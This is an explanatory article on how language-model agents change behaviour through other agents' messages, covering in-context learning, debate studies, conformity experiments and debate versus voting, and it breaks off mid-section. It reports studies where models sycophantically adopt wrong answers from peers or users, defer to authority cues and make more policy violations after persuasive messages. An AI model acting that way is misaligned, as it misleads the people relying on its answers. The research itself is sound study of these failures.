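# How Language-Model Agents Adapt by Exchanging Messages

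## What it means for an agent to adapt through messages

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads some text and writes more, and the program treats part of the output as an action, such as a web search, a command, a file edit or a message. The model then reads the result as text and continues. Developers often run several agents on one job, so that what one agent writes becomes part of what another reads. A warning or a worked answer from one agent can then change how another behaves for a long time, even though nobody has retrained the underlying model, and both useful lessons and mistakes spread this way.

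### Weights, context and memory

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a context and a set of tools. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and they normally don't change afterward. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including instructions, messages and the results of earlier actions. It has a maximum length, and a new conversation usually starts with an almost empty context. Many agents therefore have a memory store, which is a file or database outside the model. Text in the store can affect the model's output only after the program running the agent copies it into the context.

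Models can pick up a new task from the context alone, which researchers call in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) credits the term to Brown and colleagues, who used it in 2020 for a model's ability to apply what it learned in training to a new task, given a few examples or an instruction. A model shown three invented verbs with their past tenses will often form the past tense of a fourth correctly, but it loses the pattern when the conversation ends. The idea is older than large language models. Cotter and Conwell advocated "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, according to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to fit regressions to examples in its input.

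*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. A transformer block, the repeating unit of these models, has an attention layer, which gathers information from the context, followed by a feedforward layer. The paper shows that running the block with a context gives the same output as running it without one but with a small (low-rank) correction to the feedforward weights. This correction is never written into the stored weights, and it disappears when the context is removed. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to blocks with the normalisation layers that real models use. Innocenti and Achour tested the theory only on simple regression tasks, which are very different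 from an agent reading a colleague's bug report. The result therefore shows that context can have the same effect as a weight change, but it doesn't explain everything agents do with context.

### A fixed policy with a changing history

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $h$ for the agent's history, meaning everything now in its context. The agent draws its next action $a$ from

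$$a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation. Gao and colleagues include the context in $\theta$, so in their notation a new memory makes a new policy. The effect of a message is easier to see when $\theta$ stands only for the weights. When a message $m$ arrives, the probabilities change from $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ to $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, m)$.

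In a hypothetical example, an agent has to repair a database query. Given its history, it submits its repair at once with probability 0.7 and tests it first with probability 0.3. Another agent then writes that the last three untested repairs failed, and the probabilities might become 0.1 and 0.9. The message changed the history on which the probabilities are conditioned, while the parameters $\theta$ stayed the same.

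Researchers can measure such shifts directly in models whose weights are public. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, replayed recorded two-player games with the partner's latest message kept, replaced with dummy text, or deleted, and measured the probability of each action. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the real message reduced the expected rate of switching actions between rounds by about 13 percentage points compared with no message. It made almost no difference in Granite 3.3 8B, so a message in the context does not necessarily change a model's behaviour.

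### The counterfactual definition

An agent that behaves differently after a message might have done so without it. Models sample their outputs at random, so two runs can diverge even when the agent reads the same text in both. Adaptation therefore has to be defined counterfactually, as a change in the agent's later decisions that would not have happened without the message.

To make this exact, stop a run just before the message arrives. Continue it many times with the message and many times without. In each branch the agent goes on acting and taking notes, and ends up with some context, $c^{m}$ or $c^{\varnothing}$. Now give it the same later task $x$ in both branches. The agent has adapted through the message if, averaged over the continuations,

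$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c^{m}, x) \neq \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c^{\varnothing}, x).$$

The task has to be the same in both branches. Otherwise, a message that unlocks a door would count as causing adaptation just because the agent is now in a different room. The contexts can differ, because the agent's notes about the message are part of the message's effect.

The inequality, read literally, is too easy to satisfy, because almost any extra text changes some probability. In the Lorè experiments, dummy text formatted as a partner's message increased expected switching in all four models. So the useful questions are how large the difference is, on which tasks it appears, and whether a neutral message of the same form would have produced it.

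*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for running this comparison. If the log of a run records everything that affects what happens next (messages, tool results, memory contents, the choice of who speaks), then researchers can reset the team to any point, replace one message and let the rest play out. Random components can be resampled, though this adds noise. The method fails when the log misses some of the state, as when an agent has acted on a live website that has since changed. Chen and colleagues used the procedure to estimate each message's effect on final reward, but it can also test whether a message changed behaviour. On a two-agent chain, four reruns per alternative message ranked the alternatives with a correlation of 0.69 against a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict their value.

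Experimenters can test a message's effect by deleting it or by replacing it with a neutral substitute. Deletion shows what difference it made to get that message rather than none, while a neutral substitute helps to show whether the content was responsible. Deletion also gives the downstream agents an input they might never see in normal operation. This causes bias when the aim is to value the particular message, and Chen and colleagues prove that more reruns do not shrink it. Some experiments make a broader comparison. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares debating agents with agents that get the same prompts minus the other agents' answers.

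On a stricter reading, the question is what this particular run would have done if its prompt had been different. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes how to find out by editing the prompt and replaying the model's sampling with the same random numbers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that averaging the answers for individual runs should give back the distribution over the population, so the two readings have to agree in aggregate. The distribution is usually enough, and one can still get it when a commercial provider does not let users control the random seed.

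### Learning from one's own attempts, and facts for a single step

An agent can also change its behaviour through text that it wrote itself. The best-known early example is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, a language model reads the log and the score, writes a short note about what went wrong, and adds the note to memory for the next try. The memory usually held one to three notes. An agent using this loop completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text game, improving over 12 consecutive trials, while the same agent without reflection stopped improving after six or seven. *Reflexion* defines the policy as the model's weights together with its memory, and the weights never change. The method falls outside adaptation through messages only because the agent writes its own notes. If a second agent received those notes, it would adapt through messages by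 the same mechanism.

An agent that uses a fact from a message in a single step has not necessarily adapted. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) built tasks in which an agent could not act safely without a lookup route that only another agent could supply. Delivering the message raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points compared with hiding it. In other tasks, where the safe option was already on the agent's list, delivering the message raised policy violations from 1.0% to 21.4%. The first effect came from supplying missing information and the second from swaying a choice. Because each agent took one action and stopped, the experiment shows that messages influenced decisions but does not test whether agents adapted, which would require a later task.

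### Hard cases

Suppose agent A tells agent B the password to a server, and B uses it to log in. B would have been stuck without the message, but if nothing it does afterwards depends on the password, B has only received an input and has not adapted. If the server logs B out every hour, the password also affects B's later decisions, so B has adapted under the definition. This is slightly awkward, because whether B has adapted depends on how often it needs the password.

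The rule "Always test a query before submitting it" applies to every later database task, but B adapts only if the rule changes how B does those tasks. If B already tests its queries, or reads the rule and carries on as before, it has not adapted, however sound the advice. An instruction like "answer this one in French" applies to only one answer, and Gao and colleagues exclude such transient instruction-following from what they call self-evolution. They also require that the agent change itself with the aim of doing better. Adaptation through messages does not require that aim. If A's rule is bad and B follows it from then on, B has adapted for the worse.

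An agent may copy an answer once, as when B is about to write "C", sees that A wrote "D", and writes "D" instead. If B then handles the next similar question as it would have anyway, the message influenced only that one decision. The effect extends beyond that decision if B took in A's reasoning or builds on "D" three steps later. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes an experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues in which agents learned to navigate by following an expert. Naive imitators did well while the expert was there but failed once it left. Those agents learned by training, so the parallel is loose, but removing the adviser is also a good way to test whether a message's effect lasts.

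Finally, if we wipe B's context but keep its notes file, the model is exactly what it was before A wrote anything. If B opens the file at the start of its next task, A's advice is back in the context and B still acts on it, so the adaptation has survived in the file. The advice has no effect while the file stays unread. If we also delete the file, B is back where it started. With fixed weights, one can undo an adaptation by deleting text, provided one can find all the copies.

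### How long the change lasts

The shortest-lived adaptations last one conversation at most, because the message stays in the context only until the conversation ends or the context overflows. The context can overflow early. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave an agent room for 75,776 tokens (word fragments) of its own past attempts at a series of software repairs, with new attempts replacing old ones. By the last task, the context held attempts from only about 6 of the 21 earlier tasks.

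For a change to last into an agent's later tasks, something has to save the advice to a memory store and read it back. For it to last in a population, the advice has to reach agents that never got the original message, either through shared memory or because one agent repeats it to the next. The change can then persist after both A and B are gone. The test is the same at each span, except that a different agent gets the task $x$: B later in the same conversation, B in a new one, or an agent C that never received a message from A.

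### Training on messages instead

In 2023 Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication*, proposed a method with a confusingly similar name, Learning through Communication. They published it in 2025 as *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Communication Feedback*. Agents first explore: they talk to themselves, to each other, or to a teacher, and a buffer saves every token along with who produced it and what reward followed. Then comes an update phase, which trains the model on the buffer with the loss

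$$\mathcal{L}_{LTC} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{LM} + \mathcal{L}_{reinforce}.$$

The first term trains the model to predict the text of the exchanges, the second makes outputs that earned reward more likely, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to reach 91% on the same kind of household text game, compared with 78% for a version that had only imitated successful examples. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from several Wikipedia pages, training on dialogue between agents produced 33.2% exact matches, compared with 31.0% for training on an agent's monologue and 28.2% for imitation. On school mathematics problems, training on lessons from a GPT-4 teacher led to a score of 41.3%, compared with 37.7% for imitation.

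At test time, the trained agents kept their gains without GPT-4 or any messages in context, because training had moved the lessons into $\theta$. The messages caused the change, so the counterfactual condition holds. But the weights did not stay fixed, so this is weight training with conversation as its data. A practical advantage is that lessons in the weights take up no context. The trained agents used between 107 and 189 input tokens per task, while prompts with worked examples needed 836 to 1,937.

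### In context, in weights, or both

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues compared how well the routes work, using one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks: 22 repairs to one code library, 21 file-handling tasks in a simulated set of apps, 22 measurement tasks in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries on one financial database. The agent received the tasks one at a time, in five different orders. Only its first 16 attempts at each task, made before it adapted to that task, counted towards its score. The score therefore measures how earlier tasks affected performance on later ones.

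Adapting in context meant putting logs of past attempts in the model's context. The best policy kept one successful attempt per task until the context was full. Two methods adapted the weights. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes attempts more likely when they score above the average of their batch. SDPO trains the model towards what it would have written if it had seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. The table gives success rates in percent, and all results that use context use the same context policy.

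| Adaptation | Code (SWE-bench Verified) | Apps (AppWorld) | Laboratory (ScienceWorld) | Database (BIRD-Critic-SQLite) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

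Context alone gained 20.6 points on average, and GRPO alone gained 8.2. Combining the two gave the highest average but did worse than context alone on the app tasks. GRPO alone did slightly better than context alone on the database.

In the logs, agents with past attempts in context looked up far less, which may explain why context helps. On the app tasks, their visits to the documentation fell almost to zero. But they also skipped checks that the new task still needed, which may hurt them. On the database, they increasingly submitted repairs without first running a query. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking, and lookups stayed low. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that these patterns do not establish what caused the gains.

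They also tested finished agents with only their retained logs or only their trained weights. On code tasks that one agent had already seen, it solved 43.8% when complete, 32.1% with only the trained weights and 23.6% with only the logs. Logs from the other three environments raised success on the code tasks but lowered it on the app tasks.

The study is good evidence that text in its context can help an agent adapt a lot, at least with a 9-billion-parameter model over a few dozen related tasks. But all of that text came from the agent's own experience, so the study doesn't show whether text from another agent would help as much. The other agent may have faced different tasks, run on a different model, or been wrong.

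## How one message changes an agent's next decision

A message from another agent can affect later work only if it first changes a decision. Much of the research on how messages change decisions uses debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In October 2026, Batra and colleagues analyzed such debates using three open-weight models of 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B).

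### Measuring the pull of a message

The study uses 2,400 questions. A third test knowledge and reasoning, a third concern moral and political judgment, and a third involve requests that a model may have to refuse. Three copies of one model first answer each question alone. In each later round, every copy reads the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' previous responses, then answers again.

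Agents also change their answers when nobody has contradicted them, so Batra and colleagues compare debate with independent reflection, in which the same copies reconsider for as many rounds without seeing one another's answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. On questions where the agents disagreed, the researchers asked each agent to reconsider without showing it any other answer, and the agents changed 37% of their answers. The figure was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Attributing every change after a debate to influence would therefore greatly overstate the influence on Qwen3-Plus agents.

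Counting changed answers also misses a message that moves an agent only part of the way. So Batra and colleagues add the words with which the agent would begin its final answer, and read off the probability the model gives to each option. If $X$ is the agent's own earlier answer and $Y$ is the answer of a peer who disagrees, the adoption margin is

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

The margin is negative when the agent prefers its own answer, $X$, and positive when it prefers the peer's, $Y$. The influence of a message is the margin with the message minus the margin under reflection. An increase of 0.69 logits in the margin doubles the odds of $Y$ against $X$.

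### Before the agent writes anything

To find out when an agent's answer changes, Batra and colleagues cut off its written reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. The earliest cut came after the agent had read the message but before it had written any reasoning. When agents eventually changed their answer, the forced answer at that point already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases in debate and 22.3% under reflection on Qwen, 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. When agents kept their answer, the forced answer matched it 97 to 99% of the time in both conditions.

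So in about half to two thirds of the changes in debate, the agent did not need its own written reasoning to reach the new answer. Part of the gap between debate and reflection arises because the new answer is usually already in the prompt in debate, while an agent that reflects alone has to come up with it. The agents also sampled their text with some randomness, and an early reading cannot be used to predict a change caused by an unusual sample partway through.

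Batra and colleagues ran two checks on Qwen. In one, they replaced the agent's reasoning with a neutral sentence repeated to the same length. The gap stayed at about 47 points, so extra words alone do not explain it. In the other, they pasted in reasoning that the same model had written for a different question on a similar subject, and the gap shrank from 43 points to 4.6. They conclude that text that only looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect.

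That conclusion seems too strong. The gap shrank mostly because matches in reflection rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while in debate they fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. Reasoning about another question contains no information about which answer the agent will later pick, but it may weaken the influence of the agent's earlier answer, which would push the forced answer towards the runner-up. If so, the check mostly shows that the forced answer is easy to change.

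### What in the message does the work

To separate the effect of the peers' answers from that of their reasoning, Batra and colleagues showed agents only parts of the messages. On Qwen, the bare answers raised the adoption margin by 0.59 logits on average, and the reasoning, with its final-answer line removed, raised it by 1.31. The full messages raised it by 1.95, close to the sum of the two. The sum was 0.69 logits below the full-message effect on Llama and 0.43 above it on Gemma.

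Suppose a question has two options and an agent gives the peer's answer a probability of 30%. The margin is $\log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$. A shift of 0.59 brings it to −0.26, which corresponds to about 44%, so the agent still slightly prefers its own answer. A shift of 1.31 brings it to 0.46, and

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.46}} \approx 0.61,$$

so the agent now prefers the peer's answer, at about 61%. The full message would take it to 75%. An agent that started at 5% would reach only 27% after the same full message, and would usually keep its answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) cites earlier work in which the chance of a changed opinion followed a similar S-shaped curve as pressure rose, with thresholds that differed greatly between models.

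The 1.31 logits may partly reflect repetition rather than argument, because reasoning with its last line removed may still include the favoured answer, perhaps several times. Repetition alone has a large effect. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, let six small models answer a question and then inserted six lines stating a wrong answer, without attributing them to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt contained only an instruction to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Much of what looks like yielding to peers therefore also happens when no peer is mentioned, at least in models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

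The attribution still matters. In one test, Batra and colleagues swapped two labels, so that the prompt presented the peer's response as the reader's own earlier response and the reader's as the peer's. In another, they described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change shifted the logits towards the text in question.

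| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the text as the reader's own | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Moving the text within the prompt | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Track record: poor to strong | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Status: member of the public to professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description, by 0.20 logits on Qwen and nearly 1 logit on the other two models. A stated record therefore counts for more than status in all three models, so stating it could be a safeguard if it is accurate. Status can still mislead a model when the prompt gives no record. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that authority tags moved open-weight models towards an answer whether or not it was right.

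Other experiments also find that agents are strongly attached to whatever the prompt presents as their own view. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models changed their answer up to 85% of the time after opposing advice when they could not see their first choice, but favoured a choice they could see. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, had three scripted peers assert the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer stood in the prompt and on 89% when Ni and Zou hid it. Llama did the opposite, giving in on 90% when its answer was visible and 71% when it was hidden. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the attachment doesn't require a real earlier choice, since a single word implying a preference could commit a model to a moral position it had never reached independently. Whether a debate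 program shows agents their own previous answers is therefore an important design choice.

Finally, Batra and colleagues traced how peers' messages influence a model internally by blocking its attention layers from reading them. This removed all of the messages' influence on Llama and Gemma, but only 80% on Qwen. In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers carry information forward in a running internal state, which this method cannot block. Monitoring a model of this kind through attention alone would miss about a fifth of the influence.

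### Larger and newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any model Batra and colleagues tested to get their results. Most studies of larger models record answers rather than probabilities, so we can use them to check the direction of those results but not their size in logits.

The finding that an answer is more persuasive when it comes with reasons holds up fairly well. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and showed each model a wrong answer from one peer. They varied only the text the peer wrote around the answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

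| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The case selection inflates the rates, most of all for GPT-4o, and length may explain some of the longer messages' effect. But in all three models, reasoning about the actual question led to more adoption than generic text did. Compared with a bare claim that the answer is correct, generic text raised adoption in GPT-4o, made almost no difference in Qwen3-Plus and lowered adoption in DeepSeek.

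A very short reason has much less effect. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Four scripted peers who agreed on a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Adding a one-line reason raised this rate by only 2.1 percentage points, and expressing certainty lowered it by 4.2. The effect may differ with human users. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models yielded more often when a user's rebuttal contained more reasoning, yet a casual, confident rebuttal persuaded them 84.5% of the time and a fully reasoned one 56.1%.

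Competence at the task probably explains a model's resistance to persuasion better than size, which offers little protection by itself. Across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the share of correct answers lost on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% and was unrelated to the number of active parameters. The share fell as the model's own accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64). *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. Hu and Qu, however, found that susceptibility rose with size among three small Qwen models.

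Writing out reasoning first seems to help models resist wrong answers they are shown. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models seven matching wrong answers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. This seems to conflict with Batra's debates, where agents that kept their answer had nearly always settled on it before writing. The difference is probably that Batra's agents could read their own earlier reasoning in the prompt, while Soffer's models had none until they wrote it.

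There is less evidence about the most capable models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) borrows its design from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave answers they could see were wrong to match a unanimous group. Every frontier model in the study conformed to some extent. The models conformed readily when the group's answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far away. Ten other participants often had no more effect than five.

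*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, under pressure from a user. When the user simply repeated an answer, the models adopted it in 15.0% of cases. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals were slightly less effective. Of the adoptions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% first appeared after the first push. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that the newest models yield less to users on recent benchmarks. These results apply only loosely to messages between agents, because the pressure came from users. The best guess is that current frontier models are harder to sway than Batra's three models, though far from immune.

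### Weighing evidence or deferring

An agent weighs evidence when it changes its decision because a message contains information that bears on which answer is right. It defers when it changes its decision just because a peer asserted something, regardless of the reasons given. Deference can be sensible, since a peer with a good record is often right. But an agent that has only deferred has learned almost nothing, because it has gained nothing it can use on a different problem.

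Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how far a bare answer should move an agent. On a two-option question, suppose a peer is right with probability $r$, whichever option is true, and its errors are independent of the agent's own. The margin should then rise by $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. A shift of 0.59 logits is appropriate for a peer that is right 64% of the time, and 1.31 for one that is right 79% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy's bare answer should usually move the agent less.

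Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models depart from this benchmark when a user or a software tool proposes an answer. They describe the result as

$$\text{final margin} = w \times \text{earlier margin} + \text{tilt},$$

where the tilt is the push from the message. A Bayesian has $w = 1$, because new evidence adds to what one already believed and does not erase it. On arithmetic problems, nine models with 4 to 70 billion parameters had values of $w$ between 0.20 and 0.65. With $w = 0.4$, an agent that gave the proposed answer 30% behaves as if it had given it 42%, before the message has added any push. The models discounted their own earlier view, and did so more when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user.

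Several results nevertheless favour the view that agents weigh evidence. Reasons influenced agents more than bare answers did in Batra's debates, and relevant reasons influenced them more than generic text did in Hao's experiment. A peer's stated track record also influences agents more than its status does. After adjusting for how much support each agent's first answer had, Hao and colleagues found that when at least one peer had the right answer, GPT-4o agents that started out wrong adopted it about 33% of the time, while agents that started out right adopted a wrong answer about 24% of the time.

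Hussain and Nielbo provide what may be the best evidence that agents do more than defer to their peers. They scored models on keeping a right answer when peers were wrong and on accepting a right answer when peers were right. Telling a model to stand firm improved the first score but worsened the second. Asking it to reason first improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it could work out the answer. A model that only deferred would not get better at telling right peers from wrong ones. Reasoning first made almost no difference in subjects that depend on recall.

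One piece of evidence for deference is that models respond to cues that have no bearing on the answer. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue, a meaningless label. The models adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Group Blue and 4.2% when it came from Group Green. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap narrowed to 8.0% versus 4.8%. Models are also swayed when the prompt labels a text as their own, though the label does not change the argument.

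Models can also fail to use a check they are able to make. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions. When asked only to judge a solution, the models correctly rejected many of the invalid ones. When the same solutions came up while they were solving the puzzle, they adopted 93 to 100% of those they had rejected. In a further experiment, the researchers altered a model's answer internally, and its stated verdict on the proposal could then change to fit, in effect rationalising the answer.

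Ni and Zou read models' internal states at the moment an agent gave in to its peers, looking for disagreement it no longer voiced. Their questions depend on an unstated link, such as Spain in a question about the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original link ranked among the 100 most prominent words more often than an unrelated link did, by 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 to 24 points in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and 3 in Llama. Social psychologists would ask whether such an agent complied in public without accepting the answer in private.

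None of this settles which account is right. Ni and Zou point out that a model can work out the link to Spain again from the question, so finding that link does not prove that the agent still believes its first answer. Strengthening the link sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama.

Batra's early answers also fit both accounts. An agent that settles on a peer's answer before writing may have deferred to the peer, or it may have followed the peer's argument while reading and not needed to write out the same reasoning again. We cannot tell which happened from the explanation the agent then writes.

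An agent that responds to reasons may still respond badly. In 487 cases in Hao's debates, a GPT-4o agent kept its answer after reconsidering it and after seeing only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer once it saw the reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected a mistake, 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

Each of these studies measures the agent's answer to the question that the message was about, so they show that messages influence agents but not that agents adapt. The most useful experiment would test the agent on a second problem. An experimenter could let a peer correct the agent's method on one problem, remove the message and the agent's notes on the answer, keep only its notes on the method, and then set a new problem that needs the same method. An agent that had understood the correction should improve,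 or get worse if the peer's method was wrong, while an agent that had only copied the answer would do no better than before.

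## Whether discussion improves on independent answers and a vote

Reading a peer's argument often changes an agent's answer, and the change can make it better or worse. This doesn't establish whether groups that talk get better answers than groups that don't. Most of the evidence on that question comes from multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Batra and colleagues used a version of this procedure, in which copies of a model answer alone and then revise after reading one another's responses. The most common answer after the last round becomes the group's.

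A debating group has two advantages over a single agent: it makes more attempts at the question, and its members communicate. A vote over separate answers keeps the extra attempts without the communication. It also takes much less computation, since five agents that answer and then debate for two rounds write fifteen responses, while a vote needs only five. Debate is therefore worth the extra computation only if it gives better answers than the vote.

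### Debate against a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with a vote on independent answers, using groups of five identical agents on seven benchmarks. In a full debate, each agent reads every other agent's response. In a sparse debate, each reads only some of the others' responses. In a centralized debate, one agent merges the responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

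| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Centralized debate, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Most forms of debate beat a single agent, but none beat a vote on independent answers on average. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, scored nearly the same with debate as with a vote on two benchmarks, and so did groups of three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks.

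The averages probably make debate look worse than it is, because much of the vote's lead comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of full debate. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate scored about one point higher than the vote with Qwen and about one point lower with Llama. The arithmetic result is also odd because individual accuracy fell from 81% when Qwen agents answered alone to 54% in the first recorded round of debate, even though most of the answers the agents had just read were right. The 512-token limit that Choi and colleagues set for each response may be one reason. Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off 28 to 50% of a newer Qwen model's responses before they reached an answer.

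Some of the gains that earlier researchers credited to debate may have come from how answers were formatted and scored. With an older rule for extracting answers from the text, Choi and colleagues found that debate beat the vote on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### Why the expected belief does not rise

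Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. They model an agent's belief as a set of positive weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, one for each possible answer. If the weights sum to $A$, the agent gives answer $k$ with probability $\alpha_k / A$. (In the full model, the agent draws its probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights and then draws an answer, which gives each answer the same overall probability.) Let answer 1 be the right one, and let $p = \alpha_1 / A$ be the agent's belief in it.

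In each round the agent reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are right, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha_1 + c}{A + n} = \frac{pA + c}{A + n}.$$

All the agents have the same belief, so each of the $n$ answers is right with probability $p$, and $c$ is $np$ on average. The expected new belief is therefore

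$$E[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value is always its present value.

Suppose three agents each put weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability $p = 0.6$. All three answer correctly with probability 0.216, and their belief in the right answer then rises to 6/8, or 0.75. With two right answers (probability 0.432) it becomes 0.625, with one (0.288) it becomes 0.5, and with none (0.064) it becomes 0.375. Some groups move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average belief, weighted by these probabilities, is still 0.6.

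The theorem is about one agent's belief, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of the group's vote. In this example, a vote over the initial answers is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, and a vote after one round of debate with probability 0.642. The later vote is slightly less accurate because all three agents have read the same answers, so an unlucky set of answers now misleads all of them.

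In the experiments, individual accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the model predicts, but debate sometimes lowered it. On formal logic, for example, the accuracy of Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth.

Choi and colleagues then tried to make debate favour correct answers. When they used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, average accuracy in a five-round debate rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the 76.9% of a plain vote. Agents clearly do reach right answers in debates and then abandon them. Without the key, the researchers had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, or sometimes copy the majority's answer. This improved accuracy, but the averages stayed just below that of the vote.

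### Where the premises fail

The proof relies on four simplifications, and real agents can violate all of them.

The martingale argument assumes that the average belief of the peers an agent reads equals its own. But if a weak agent believes the right answer with probability 0.4 and its stronger peers believe it with probability 0.7, reading them will raise the weak agent's belief on average. Choi and colleagues reply that in a mixed group where everyone reads everyone, the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale, because the strong agents lose what the weak ones gain. That reply assumes that the strong agents give the weak ones as much weight as they receive from them, whereas a good team would learn which member to listen to.

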